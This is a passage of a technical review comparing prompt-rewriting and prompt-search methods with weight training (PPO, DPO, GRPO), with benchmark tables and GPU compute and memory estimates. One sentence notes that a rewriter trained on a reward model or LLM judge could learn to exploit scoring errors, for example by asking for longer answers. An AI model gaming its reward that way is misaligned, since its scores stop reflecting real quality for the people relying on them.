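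The length correction cut BPO's average gain on AlpacaEval roughly in half. For GPT-4-turbo, it removed nearly all of an 8.5-point gain. This would be expected if the rewritten prompts mostly led to longer answers. But Llama-3-70B kept most of its gain, so length does not fully explain the improvement. On Arena-Hard, BPO made almost no difference on average and clearly hurt two models.

BPO added 1.9 points averaged over the three measures, but it lowered the average for GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen2-72B. Zheng, Liang and colleagues were comparing BPO with their own method, so they had an interest in a modest score for it, but Qwen2-72B declined on all three measures. All six models are now old, and a rewriter from 2023 may help current ones even less.

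*P3* (2025), which proposes another rewriting method, also uses BPO as a baseline. Its Arena-Hard figures for GPT-4-turbo with BPO and with PAS are identical to those in the PAS paper. They may have been copied, so they add little independent evidence.

On questions with checkable answers, *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers* (2025) compared BPO with a later rewriter called FIPO. The tests covered science, school maths, reasoning and everyday physics. These are the average scores:

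| Model that answered | BPO | FIPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Tülu-2-7B, trained with DPO | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 35.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.0 | 53.2 |

BPO performed best only on Llama-2-7B-chat, the model its rewriter was trained from. That could be a coincidence, but a rewriter may produce prompts that suit its own model family.

These later tests compare rewriters with one another or with the user's original prompt. They do not repeat the comparison of BPO with PPO and DPO, so the evidence on that comparison still comes from the two Vicuna models.

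### Later rewriters

PAS avoids some of BPO's errors by leaving the user's words alone, so a text that the user wants summarised stays intact. It adds a short note after the prompt, and its training instructions set a target of 30 words or fewer for that note. In one example, a user asks how many birds are on the ground after someone shoots one of ten birds in a tree. PAS adds a warning that the question contains a logical trap, and the main model then answers correctly.

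PAS trains on 9,000 prompts with notes that a language model wrote and checked, and uses no preference pairs. With a rewriter based on Qwen2-7B, it raised the average of the three benchmark scores by 8.0 points, compared with 1.9 for BPO. But BPO's rewriter is based on Llama-2-7B, an older model. When Zheng, Liang and colleagues also based PAS on Llama-2-7B, it led BPO by 3.4 points, but by only 0.9 on the length-controlled measure.

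Human raters also judged PAS, but only against no rewriting. The share of answers with full marks rose from 16% to 28%, averaged over eight kinds of question. These ratings are better evidence for prompt rewriting in general than a language model's verdict, but they did not test BPO.

In *FIPO*, Lu, An and colleagues (2024) applied preference training to the rewriter itself. They collected 30,000 pairs of rewritten prompts, each with one by GPT-4 (chosen) and one by GPT-3.5-turbo (rejected). They then trained rewriters with SFT, DPO and IPO, and had Tülu-2-7B answer the rewritten questions from five benchmarks.

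| Rewriter | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.8% |
| Best version with 13 billion parameters | 44.9% |
| 70 billion parameters, SFT | 47.0% |
| 70 billion parameters, DPO | 49.1% |
| 70 billion parameters, IPO | 50.9% |
| 70 billion parameters, IPO with repeated self-improvement | 52.1% |

Imitating good rewrites was not enough here. BPO relies on imitation with an even smaller model, so these results help explain why it performed weakly on tasks with right and wrong answers. They are still consistent with its gains in preference tests, where a fuller answer can win without being more accurate.

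FIPO's best scores are hard to interpret because its rewriter sometimes puts the answer in the prompt. When asked to improve a question about the average of four numbers, it wrote a prompt that included the answer, 44.25. Lu and colleagues say this happened in less than 10% of cases, mostly in calculations. The rewriter had 70 billion parameters and the answering model had 7 billion, so even a few such leaks can account for a good part of a four-point gain. The PAS warning about the birds is a milder case of the same problem, since spotting the trap is most of the puzzle.

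Rewriting can also make prompts worse as instructions. In the PrefPO experiments with difficult formatting requests, Singhal and colleagues asked a language model to rate the prompts themselves out of six. The originals scored 5.50, PrefPO's versions 5.16 and TextGrad's 2.76. TextGrad's prompts were almost 15 times as long as the originals, and PrefPO's were nearly five times as long.

The more recent *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter prompt writer on how well its prompts work. The prompt writer is given ten questions with another model's answers and whether each was correct, and it writes one prompt for the whole task. The other model tries the questions again with that prompt, and its accuracy becomes the reward for GRPO. Unlike BPO's rewriter, this prompt writer gets the other model's mistakes as input, and training favours only prompts that help.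 The finished prompt is fixed, so no rewriter has to run on each request.

On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, prompts from the trained writer raised accuracy by 16.8 points over the plain questions, compared with 5.5 points for the same writer before training. Accuracy was 52% with the trained writer's prompts and 45% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model. On PlanBench, a set of planning problems, the trained writer's prompts led to lower accuracy than prompts by Claude Opus 5, at 47% compared with 58%.

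RLPE needs a program that can check the answers. To train a rewriter like BPO's with RLPE, a team would have to replace that program with a reward model or an LLM judge. Like a PPO policy, the rewriter could then learn to exploit errors in the scores, for example by asking for longer answers.

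## Using prompt methods and weight training together

On tasks with checkable answers, changing both the prompt and the weights usually works better than changing only one, but often by just a few points. Much less evidence exists on human preferences, and it comes mainly from Cheng and colleagues' tests of BPO on models trained with PPO or DPO.

A team can combine prompt methods and weight training in four main ways: add a prompt to a trained model, alternate between prompt search and weight training, train a prompt writer and the weights at the same time, or train the effect of a prompt into the weights so that the model no longer needs the prompt.

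### Adding a prompt to a trained model

The simplest procedure is to finish PPO or DPO, freeze the weights, and then write a system prompt, search for one, or put a rewriter in front of the model. A search should run on the trained model, because training changes which mistakes the prompt has to correct. BPO doesn't need this search, because it uses the same rewriter for every model.

Starting with the prompt also lets a team use a good prompt to get better answers from the model, then train on those answers.

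### Alternating prompt search and fine-tuning

Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, proposed alternating the two. Their method, BetterTogether, has three steps:

1. Search for a good prompt for the original model. The search collects the model's own correct solutions to training questions, tries different selections of them as worked examples, and keeps the selection that scores best.
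2. Run the model with this prompt on the training questions, and fine-tune it on the attempts that ended in a correct answer. The training data show the plain prompt in place of the optimised one.
3. Search for a prompt again, now with the new weights.

The team tested every order of these steps on instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The tasks, all with checkable answers, were HotpotQA, GSM8K and Iris, in which the model identifies a flower's species from its measurements. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The Iris column excludes Llama-2 because it classified too few flowers correctly at the start to provide training data.

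| Steps | HotpotQA | GSM8K | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7 | 45.7 | 37.0 |
| Prompt search | 38.0 | 50.1 | 68.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 23.3 | 46.6 | 33.3 |
| Prompt search twice | 37.6 | 50.0 | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuning twice | 23.8 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| Prompt search, then fine-tuning | 37.3 | 50.7 | 37.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then prompt search | 36.9 | 51.3 | 72.7 |
| Prompt search, fine-tuning, prompt search | 39.7 | 50.0 | 66.0 |

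Some combination did best in seven of the nine pairs of model and task. In five of those seven, it beat the best single method by 1.5 points or less. The largest lead, 7.4 points, was on Iris, whose test set has only 50 flowers.

Most of the improvement here came from prompt search, and fine-tuning alone barely helped. The training was also plain SFT on the model's own correct answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a prompt adds to a strong reinforcement learning run.

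### Prompt search followed by reinforcement learning

In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2026) replaced the fine-tuning with GRPO. They first ran the prompt search MIPROv2, then kept its prompts fixed and trained the weights. Some of their systems call the model several times per task, so they adapted GRPO to compare outputs from the same step across different attempts. Every step in an attempt receives that attempt's final score.

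The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on three tasks. In Banking77, the model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories, and in HoVer, it finds documents relevant to a claim. Both tasks have checkable answers. In PAPILLON, the system must get help from an outside model without revealing the user's private details, and an LLM judge scores the result. The table gives the starting score and the gain in points.

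| Task and model | Start | Prompt search | GRPO | Sum of the two gains | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, Llama | 58.4 | +1.0 | +5.3 | +6.3 | +5.3 |
| Banking77, Qwen | 64.6 | +1.3 | +0.3 | +1.6 | +4.5 |
| PAPILLON, Llama | 76.2 | +7.7 | +7.7 | +15.4 | +10.3 |
| PAPILLON, Qwen | 78.3 | −0.2 | +5.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| HoVer, Llama | 59.5 | +3.9 | +0.7 | +4.6 | +8.8 |
| HoVer, Qwen | 60.6 | +8.7 | +10.4 | +19.1 | +10.9 |
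| Average | 66.3 | +3.7 | +4.9 | +8.6 | +7.1 |

The paper's headline gain of 11% is relative to the starting score. The combination gained 7.1 points on average, 2.2 more than GRPO alone. It beat both single methods in four of the six cases, tied with GRPO in one and lost to it in one. With prompt search, the PAPILLON scores varied by about four to six points between runs of the same method, so those two rows are weak evidence for or against the combination.

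Better training can also make up for a missing prompt search. The team later tried another version of GRPO on HoVer with Qwen, using a different loss and more tuning. It scored 75.3 without any prompt search, compared with 71.5 for the combination in the main experiment.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) switches between prompt optimisation and weight training much more often. It runs GEPA before every six training steps and keeps four or eight prompts instead of one. For each question, the policy makes the same number of attempts with each prompt, and an algorithm related to GRPO compares all the attempts in one group. Training therefore favours attempts that succeeded because of a better prompt as well as those that succeeded by luck.

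The main tasks had checkable answers. The team fitted curves to the training runs to estimate where accuracy would level off. For predicting the output of code, the estimated ceiling was 47.4% with the combination and 43.0% with reinforcement learning alone. The corresponding ceilings were 49.2% and 46.4% on maths, and 25.0% and 17.3% on a hard version of HoVer. These ceilings are partly extrapolations, but measured accuracy during training was also higher with the combination.

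The combination also changed the weights less. At the same accuracy, its KL divergence from the original model was up to 70% lower, which seems to have left the model better able to learn something new. The team took models already trained on maths and trained them on HoVer with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model that had learned maths by reinforcement learning alone fell to about zero accuracy within 40 steps. The model trained with the combination learned HoVer almost as well as an untrained one.

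### Training a prompt writer and the weights at once

MetaTuner, which Bo, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models*, produces a new prompt and a new set of weight changes for every question. One language model takes the question as input, and its first layers feed two branches, one that generates the prompt and one that outputs the weight changes. A second language model then uses both to answer the question.

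The weight changes use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large weight matrix. The branch therefore only has to produce a small number of values.

The two branches need different training. A small change in the weights produces a small change in the answer's probability, so ordinary gradients work. A prompt consists of separate words, and gradients can't pass through the choice of a word. MetaTuner therefore uses two losses:

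$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}(\phi_s, \phi_q) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}}(\phi_s, \phi_p)$$

Here $\phi_s$ stands for the shared layers, $\phi_q$ for the weight branch and $\phi_p$ for the prompt branch. The first loss trains the shared layers and the weight branch to make the correct answer more probable, using prompts from a frozen copy of the prompt branch. The second trains the shared layers and the prompt branch with SFT on prompts that the system wrote itself and that led to correct answers. After several batches, the latest prompt branch replaces the frozen copy.

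Bo and colleagues compared MetaTuner with other methods on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 3 billion parameters. The table shows each method's average score across MATH, GSM8K, HotpotQA and CosmosQA, a set of common-sense questions.

| Method | 7B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.7 | 23.9 |
| BPO | 54.2 | 48.4 |
| PPO | 58.4 | 48.4 |
| DPO | 60.0 | 49.9 |
| BetterTogether | 62.9 | 57.6 |
| MetaTuner without the prompt loss | 67.4 | 64.1 |
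| MetaTuner without the answer loss | 67.7 | 64.0 |
| MetaTuner without shared layers | 67.4 | 64.1 |
| MetaTuner | 68.6 | 65.1 |

Removing any one of the three features lowers MetaTuner's score by only about a point, and each reduced version still beats BetterTogether by at least 4.5 points. Most of MetaTuner's lead must therefore come from something else, perhaps from fitting the prompt and weights to each question or from the SFT that both networks get first.

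On GSM8K with the 7B model, OPRO's fixed prompt scored 75.1%, higher than the combined method BetterTogether (67.9%) and DPO (63.7%) but lower than MetaTuner (78.9%). BetterTogether's result is an exception to Bo and colleagues' conclusion that combined methods consistently beat single ones.

The table is also a rare comparison of BPO with PPO and DPO outside Cheng and colleagues' paper. BPO trailed both on the 7B model and roughly matched PPO on the 3B model. But the table measures accuracy, and the PPO and DPO models weren't trained on human preferences, so the results don't directly test Cheng and colleagues' claim about BPO.

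### Training a prompt's effect into the weights

*Context distillation* trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. To fix the advice on the dying basil this way, a team would put the instruction to list causes and checks in front of many requests and collect the answers. It would then delete the instruction and train the model to give the same answers to the original requests. If $c$ is the added text, the aim is to minimise

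$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) did this at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, using a long prompt of example conversations as $c$. After this training, the model no longer has to process the prompt with every request. The second step of BetterTogether is a simple form of the same idea, since it shows the model the plain prompt and trains it on answers generated with the optimised one.

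In the original form, the teacher is a fixed model. Newer versions sample from the policy as it changes. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *P²O*, use such a version to repair a weakness of GRPO, which learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails. P²O goes through these steps in each pass over the data:

1. The policy makes six attempts at each question. If at most one is correct, the question goes into a set of hard questions.
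2. GEPA searches for added instructions, called templates, that help the current policy with the hard questions.
3. In the next pass, the policy attempts the hard questions with these templates.
4. GRPO scores the attempts as usual, but the update changes their probability given the original question, without the template.

When the policy writes an answer $\tilde y$ with a template's help, P²O updates the weights along $A(x, \tilde y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)$, where $A$ is the advantage and $x$ is the prompt without the template. Some tokens make sense only with the template, so P²O skips any token whose probability falls to less than a hundredth of its value, or rises more than tenfold, when the template is removed.

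The training questions were maths problems, so all rewards were checkable. Across six maths benchmarks, P²O beat GRPO by 3.9 to 8.2 points in all six combinations of training set and model (Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B). Giving GRPO eight attempts per question, the same total as P²O, did not help.

GRPO's scores varied a good deal. On one dataset, the 4B model scored 60.5% with six attempts per question, 56.4% with eight, and 55.2% with six attempts but twice as many questions. A single four-point gain could therefore be partly chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead in all six settings.

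The templates themselves raised the success rate across all 1,980 hard questions from 48% to 53%. The paper also reports that, of 559 questions the policy had failed six times, it solved 202 at least once in six new attempts with a template. This second result overstates how much the templates helped, because the policy would have solved some of those questions on further attempts without one.

### Order, and prompts that outlive their weights

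A prompt that suits one set of weights can fail with another, so repeating the prompt search after training is a sensible precaution. In the Iris results above, prompt search raised accuracy to 68.3%, fine-tuning then lowered it to 37.4%, and a new search brought it back to 66.0%. The order made much less difference on the other two tasks, and Soylu and colleagues found no order that was best in every case.

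MetaTuner gives similar evidence. When Bo and colleagues replaced the frozen copy of the prompt branch less often, so that prompts lagged behind the weights, accuracy fell, and fell more on the smaller model.

A model can also come to depend on a prompt it was trained with. In one experiment, Lu, Zhang and colleagues kept the template in the question during the weight update, then tested the model without templates. Its average score fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, below the 60.5% that plain GRPO achieved. A team that trains with a special prompt should either keep using it or distil it into the weights.

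Prompts that give better results at first do not always train a better policy. Templates written by Kimi-K2, a much stronger model, initially gave an average accuracy of 24.4% on held-out hard questions, compared with 16.2% for templates written by the original Qwen3-4B. Yet in this test the policy trained with Kimi-K2's templates ended at 57.9%, while the one trained with Qwen3-4B's ended at 64.2%. Lu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger templates led to reasoning too different from the policy's own for it to learn.

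How long to spend on each part before switching is the subject of Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*. Their search changes prompts and also the surrounding code, which formats tool results and decides when the model must stop. They compared one long phase of training and one long search with short alternating phases, using Qwen3.5-2B:

| Schedule | Search questions | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|
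| All training, then all search | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| 1 pass over the data, then 10 rounds of search, repeated | 45.9% | 24.8% |
| 0.6 of a pass, then 6 rounds, repeated | 48.3% | 24.8% |
| 0.2 of a pass, then 6 rounds, repeated | 50.1% | 28.3% |
| Switch when the training score stops improving | 52.8% | 26.5% |

Long phases fit the program and the model too closely to versions of each other that then change. Searches can also be too short. With only two rounds of search per cycle on maths, the search selected a version of the program that had scored well by luck, the model adapted to it, and the run became unstable.

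Search can also start too early. On maths, search alone reached only 0.4%, because the model kept reaching its length limit before giving an answer. After a little training had shortened its answers, a brief search helped more than a search ten times as long had on the original model.

These scores are somewhat optimistic, since Kim and colleagues used the test questions to pick each run's best checkpoint, and the maths test has only 60 problems. They also tested a version of alternation that searched only over prompts. It beat both single methods on maths and chess puzzles but did worse than training alone on the search questions, so combining a prompt method with training does not always help.

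### When the gains add up

Prompts and training may improve different things. A prompt can supply information missing from the request, while training changes the model's general behaviour. In that case, the gains should roughly add up. But both may instead increase the same qualities, such as length and detail, and then the second method applied would add little.

Adding percentage points is only a rough test, because independent improvements can look like overlap when scores are high. Suppose each method multiplies the odds of a good answer by 2.25. A model that starts at 20% reaches 36% with one method and 56% with both, slightly more than the 52% predicted by adding the gains. A model that starts at 80% reaches 90% with one and 95% with both, although adding the gains would predict 100%.

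On HoVer with Qwen, the gains from prompt search and GRPO clearly overlapped. Prompt search alone raised the score by 8.7 points and GRPO alone by 10.4, but using both raised it by only 10.9. High scores don't explain the small combined gain. If the gains were independent, the same calculation with odds would give about 78%, but the combination reached only 71.5%.

Example queries from HoVer suggest that prompt search and GRPO both taught the system to search with keywords instead of complete sentences. For a claim about two actors in a web series, the original system searched with a complete sentence and found none of the three documents it needed. After prompt search, it used the query "Alex Wise Iron Fist character" and found two. After GRPO, it used a longer string of names and found all three.

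Other results fit the idea that prompts supply missing information. One hard problem in P²O's training data is to find the smallest sphere that can hold four balls. The policy used a flat arrangement of three balls with one on top until a template supplied a ratio needed for the calculation and an instruction to consider a regular tetrahedron. The smaller weight changes in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments also suggest that prompts can carry task knowledge that training would otherwise have to add to the weights.

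*Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) likewise attributes a model's knowledge of chemistry to fine-tuning and its guidance on the task at hand to prompts. But it also found that the benefit of fine-tuning depended heavily on the quality of the prompt.

Neither explanation covers HoVer with Llama, where the combination gained 8.8 points and the separate gains add up to only 4.6. Ziems, Soylu and colleagues think the prompt made the training itself more effective. They argue that a model that starts too weak produces few high-scoring attempts to learn from, especially in complex systems like the one for HoVer, and that better prompts help it produce more. P²O relies on the same effect. This effect seems most likely to help when the task is hard for the starting model.

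The studies differ in how closely their rewards resemble human preferences:

| Study | Combination | Source of the reward or score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | BPO on top of PPO or DPO | Human and GPT-4 preferences in training, LLM judges in testing |
| Soylu and colleagues | Prompt search alternating with SFT | Checkable answers |
| Ziems, Soylu and colleagues | Prompt search, then GRPO | Checkable answers, and an LLM judge for PAPILLON |
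| Tiwari and colleagues | GEPA alternating with reinforcement learning | Mostly checkable answers, with one task scored by a rubric |
| Bo and colleagues | Prompt writer and weights together | Checkable answers |
| Lu, Zhang and colleagues | GRPO with distilled templates | Checkable answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Prompt and code search alternating with SFT | Checkable answers |

Longer or more detailed answers earn no extra credit on maths problems, so the studies with checkable answers can't show whether prompts and preference training both gain by adding length. Results from using BPO on top of DPO could show this in principle, but they were mixed and not corrected for length, so they don't settle the question.

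## What each method costs in GPU compute

When the Tülu 3 developers ran PPO and DPO on the same prompts, PPO took 14 times as many GPU-hours. GPUs are the chips that train and run language models, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. PPO uses more compute because it holds four models in memory, trains two of them and generates its own answers. Prompt-level methods need little compute to set up, but most of them add compute to every later request, so which method uses the least compute overall depends partly on how many requests the model will serve.

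### Memory

Training a weight takes far more memory than storing it. In the usual 16-bit format, a weight occupies 2 bytes. To train it with Adam, the most common optimizer, the software also keeps a more precise 4-byte copy, a 4-byte gradient and two 4-byte running averages of past gradients. That makes 18 bytes, while a frozen weight needs only 2. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

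| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | policy | none | 126 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference model | 140 GB |
| PPO | policy, critic | reference model, reward model | 280 GB |

Most of the projects below use Nvidia A100 or H100 GPUs, which usually have 80 GB of memory each. Even SFT therefore needs two of them, and PPO needs four.

Real runs need more memory because these totals leave out activations, the intermediate results the network keeps to compute gradients. Activations grow with the length of the answers and the number of answers processed at once. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, measured memory in a PPO run that trained a policy and a critic with 4 billion parameters each. They count 16 bytes per trained weight because their gradients take 2 bytes, so the two models should take up 16 GB on each of the eight GPUs. Memory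 use peaked at 22 GB, and the software had reserved 32 GB.

The Tülu 3 developers computed the reference model's log-probabilities before DPO and saved them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this would reduce DPO's memory use from 140 GB to 126 GB, the same as SFT. Their dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model had 271,409 pairs, and storing two log-probabilities for each pair takes only about 2 MB. They also ran the chosen and rejected answers through the model separately instead of together, to reduce the memory used by activations. Neither change made a noticeable difference to the training loss. PPO can't save the reference model's log-probabilities in advance because it samples new answers for every batch.

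LoRA, which freezes the model and trains only small added matrices, saves much more memory. If the matrices have 40 million weights in total, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 GB for the frozen weights and 0.7 GB for training the matrices. DPO then needs no separate copy of the reference model, because switching the matrices off restores the original model.

Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, applied the same idea to PPO. Switching LoRA off turns the policy back into the reference model and the critic back into the reward model, which saved about 20% of the memory. Their Hydra-RLHF goes further. It starts from one network with two outputs, one for the next token and one for the score, and adds one set of LoRA matrices for the policy and another for the critic. A single copy of the base model then does the work of four. These are their figures for Llama-7B, per GPU:

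| Method | Answers at once | Models | Activations | Total | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, all weights trained (estimate) | 1 | 112 GB | 101 GB | 220 GB | not measured |
| PPO with LoRA | 1 | 53 GB | 13 GB | 68 GB | 18.8 s |
| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 16 GB | 53 GB | 71 GB | 6.5 s |

Hydra-PPO used about as much memory as PPO with LoRA, but it used that memory to process four answers at once, which cut the time per answer by 65%. Nearly all of the time saved came from generating and scoring answers faster, since the weight updates took about 1.5 seconds with either method.

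The effect on quality depended on the model. With Llama-7B, GPT-4 preferred Hydra-PPO's answers in 55.5% of comparisons with the other methods, compared with 50.7% for PPO with LoRA and 48.6% for SFT. With the smaller OPT-1.3B, PPO with LoRA did better, with 56.6% against Hydra-PPO's 52.3%. A version that shared one set of LoRA matrices between the policy and the critic did worse than SFT on Llama-7B. Santacroce's team considered full PPO too computationally demanding to run, so the experiment does not show how much quality is lost by using LoRA instead. Hydra-RLHF also needs preference pairs from the start, not an ordinary SFT dataset, because it trains both outputs together.

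### Operations per token

A common way to estimate compute is to count arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through a model takes about 2 operations per parameter, and running it through and updating the weights takes about 6. The estimate ignores the compute needed to relate each token to all earlier ones, which becomes important in very long texts.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* counts 6 operations for the policy in DPO, plus a pass through the reference model. Li and colleagues count 16 for PPO, a figure that leaves out generation and includes no reference or reward model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8 for GRPO without a reference model and 10 with one. The table combines these counts, assuming all models are the same size.

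| Work on each token | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate it | | 2 | 2 |
| Record the policy's probability | | 2 | |
| Reference model | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward model | | 2 | |
| Critic's prediction | | 2 | |
| Update the policy | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Update the critic | | 6 | |
| **Total** | **8** | **22** | **10** |

The GRPO column is for runs where a program checks the answers. Using a reward model instead would add 2 operations. GRPO also needs several answers to each prompt, so a run can use more compute in total even if it uses less per token.

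PPO's total assumes one pass over each batch. Each extra pass adds 12 operations, so the four passes that Huang and colleagues used for their Reddit summaries bring the total to 58. Reusing a batch can also make training fail. Li and colleagues looked back at 74 of their own runs on maths problems. Of the 29 that took more than one update step per batch, 23 became unstable, compared with 8 of the 45 that took a single step. The runs also differed in other ways, including their rewards and starting models, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference.

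Many teams save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them when needed. This raises the compute for an update from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token, in both PPO and DPO.

### Where the time goes in a PPO run

Generating answers takes more GPU time than operation counts suggest. A GPU can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, but it has to generate a new answer one token at a time, which leaves much of its capacity idle.

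Li and colleagues timed each part of their PPO run. They trained a version of Qwen3-4B on maths problems with eight A100s, and sampled 1,024 answers of up to 5,120 tokens at each step. The typical step took 582 seconds:

| Part of the step | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 181 | 31% |
| Recording the policy's probabilities | 43 | 7% |
| Critic's predictions | 38 | 7% |
| Updating the policy | 160 | 27% |
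| Updating the critic | 151 | 26% |
| Advantages and copying weights | 6 | 1% |

Generation took four times as long as recording the policy's probabilities for the same tokens, although the two need about the same number of operations. The critic's predictions and updates took 189 seconds, about a third of the step. GRPO has no critic, so it saves this time.

The run of 300 steps took 388 GPU-hours and raised average accuracy on four test sets from 40.0% to 41.8%. The starting model had already had 700 steps of PPO training, which may be why the gain was small. A program checked the answers and there was no KL penalty, so the run needed neither a reward model nor a reference model. If each of these models added a pass of about 40 seconds per step, PPO on human preferences would take about 440 GPU-hours with the same settings.

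Limiting answers to 4,096 tokens reduced training compute to 327 GPU-hours, but average accuracy in the checks during training fell from 48.3% to 46.6%. Li and colleagues also tried freezing a well-trained critic and using its predictions as the reward. This reduced compute to 281 GPU-hours and gave nearly the same final accuracy, 41.1%. However, they had used about 940 GPU-hours to train that critic and the starting policy. Each run saved 107 GPU-hours, so nine runs would be needed to offset that preparation.

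When answers are long, generating them can take up most of each training step. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that generation took 81% of each step in reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model.

### GPU-hours in published projects

For InstructGPT, the best-known early example, Ouyang and colleagues report compute in petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a whole day). SFT of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9, PPO took 60, and the original training of GPT-3 took 3,640. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 400 trillion operations per second, so these figures correspond to about 300, 3,600 and 220,000 H100-hours. PPO used 12 times as much compute as SFT but less than 2% as much as pretraining. The PPO figure includes the pretraining updates that the team mixed in to protect GPT-3's other skills.

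Recent open projects report training times and GPU counts, which makes their compute easier to compare. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) used LoRA to train models that compare pairs of texts. It reports 32.6 hours on one H100 for DPO and about 80 hours on two to four H100s for GRPO. *Olmo 3* reports about 18 hours on 64 GPUs for each DPO run of its 32-billion-parameter model. After the first release, its developers continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The table lists GPU-hours, which are hours multiplied by the number of GPUs.

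| Project | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, test during development | 32 | 448 (PPO) | 14 |
| Tülu 3, final 8B model | 80 | 520 (PPO) | 6.5 |
| Tülu 3, final 70B model | 1,216 | 2,880 (PPO) | 2.4 |
| *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* | 33 | 160–320 (GRPO) | 5–10 |
| *Olmo 3*, 32B model | 1,152 | 112,896 (GRPO, last 21 days) | 98 |

Only the first row compares DPO with PPO on human-style preferences. The 448 GPU-hours for PPO don't include training the reward model. Training a similar reward model for the final 8-billion-parameter model took 72 GPU-hours. In the other Tülu 3 rows and in *Olmo 3*, reinforcement learning came after DPO and mostly used tasks with checkable answers, so the two stages served different purposes.

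The ratio varies so much because teams choose how long to run reinforcement learning. DPO has a natural stopping point because its dataset contains a fixed number of pairs, but in reinforcement learning the policy can keep sampling answers for as long as the scores improve. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the released reinforcement learning run took 763 GPU-hours, compared with about 17,200 for SFT. For *CantoneseLLM v2*, reinforcement learning took 1,697 hours, compared with 327 for all the earlier training stages together.

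Published totals often leave out failed runs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* excludes tests, retries and discarded runs from its total. *CantoneseLLM v2* includes failed reinforcement learning runs, which raise its total from 1,697 to 2,472 GPU-hours.

DPO can take very little GPU time on small datasets. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) reports training three DPO models with LoRA, each in two and a half to four hours on a single GPU.

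Searching for good settings can take much more compute than the final run. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of β and learning rate. The grid for the 8-billion-parameter model alone took 1,578 GPU-hours, about 20 times as much as Tülu 3's final DPO run at that size. The whole study, including evaluation and some Llama models, took 11,849 GPU-hours.

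A team can't safely skip the search for good settings, because the worst settings left models below their SFT starting point, and the best settings for one model size or dataset often did poorly on another. But it can stop most runs early. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings was already informative after 20% to 30% of training. If a full run takes 80 GPU-hours, testing nine settings in full would take 720 GPU-hours. Stopping all nine runs after a quarter of training and finishing only the best would take 240.

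### Setting up a prompt-level method

Writing a prompt by hand uses GPU time only for a few test requests. An automatic prompt search uses more because it runs the model many times, but it never updates the weights.

In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, GRPO used between 3.4 and 13 times as many rollouts as GEPA. A rollout in a prompt search takes 2 operations per parameter per token, while one in GRPO takes at least 8. GRPO therefore used roughly 14 to 50 times as many operations if the rollouts were equally long. The gap in GPU time is probably smaller, because generation is the slow part and both methods need it. GEPA also uses compute to run the language model that reads the failures and writes new prompts.

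Cheng and colleagues present BPO partly as a way to avoid the high cost of training, but it still needs a trained rewriter. They list their hardware but give no GPU-hours, so readers can only estimate how much compute each method used. The estimate below is for 7-billion-parameter models. It assumes 300 tokens for an original prompt and its rewrite together, 400 tokens for a prompt with one answer, and one pass over the data for DPO and the reward model.

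| Training | Tokens | Operations per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| BPO's rewriter, three passes over 14,395 examples | 13 million | 78 million |
| DPO, 14,395 pairs | 12 million | 92 million |
| PPO, 16,000 answers, and its reward model | 18 million | 210 million |

On this estimate, training the rewriter took about as much compute as DPO. The DPO run would have taken about half an hour on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed. It would have taken about three hours at the rate of the PPO run on A100s described above, which was about 60 trillion operations per second per GPU. PPO would have taken between one and seven GPU-hours, and probably more if generation was slow. All of these runs used little compute compared with the projects above.

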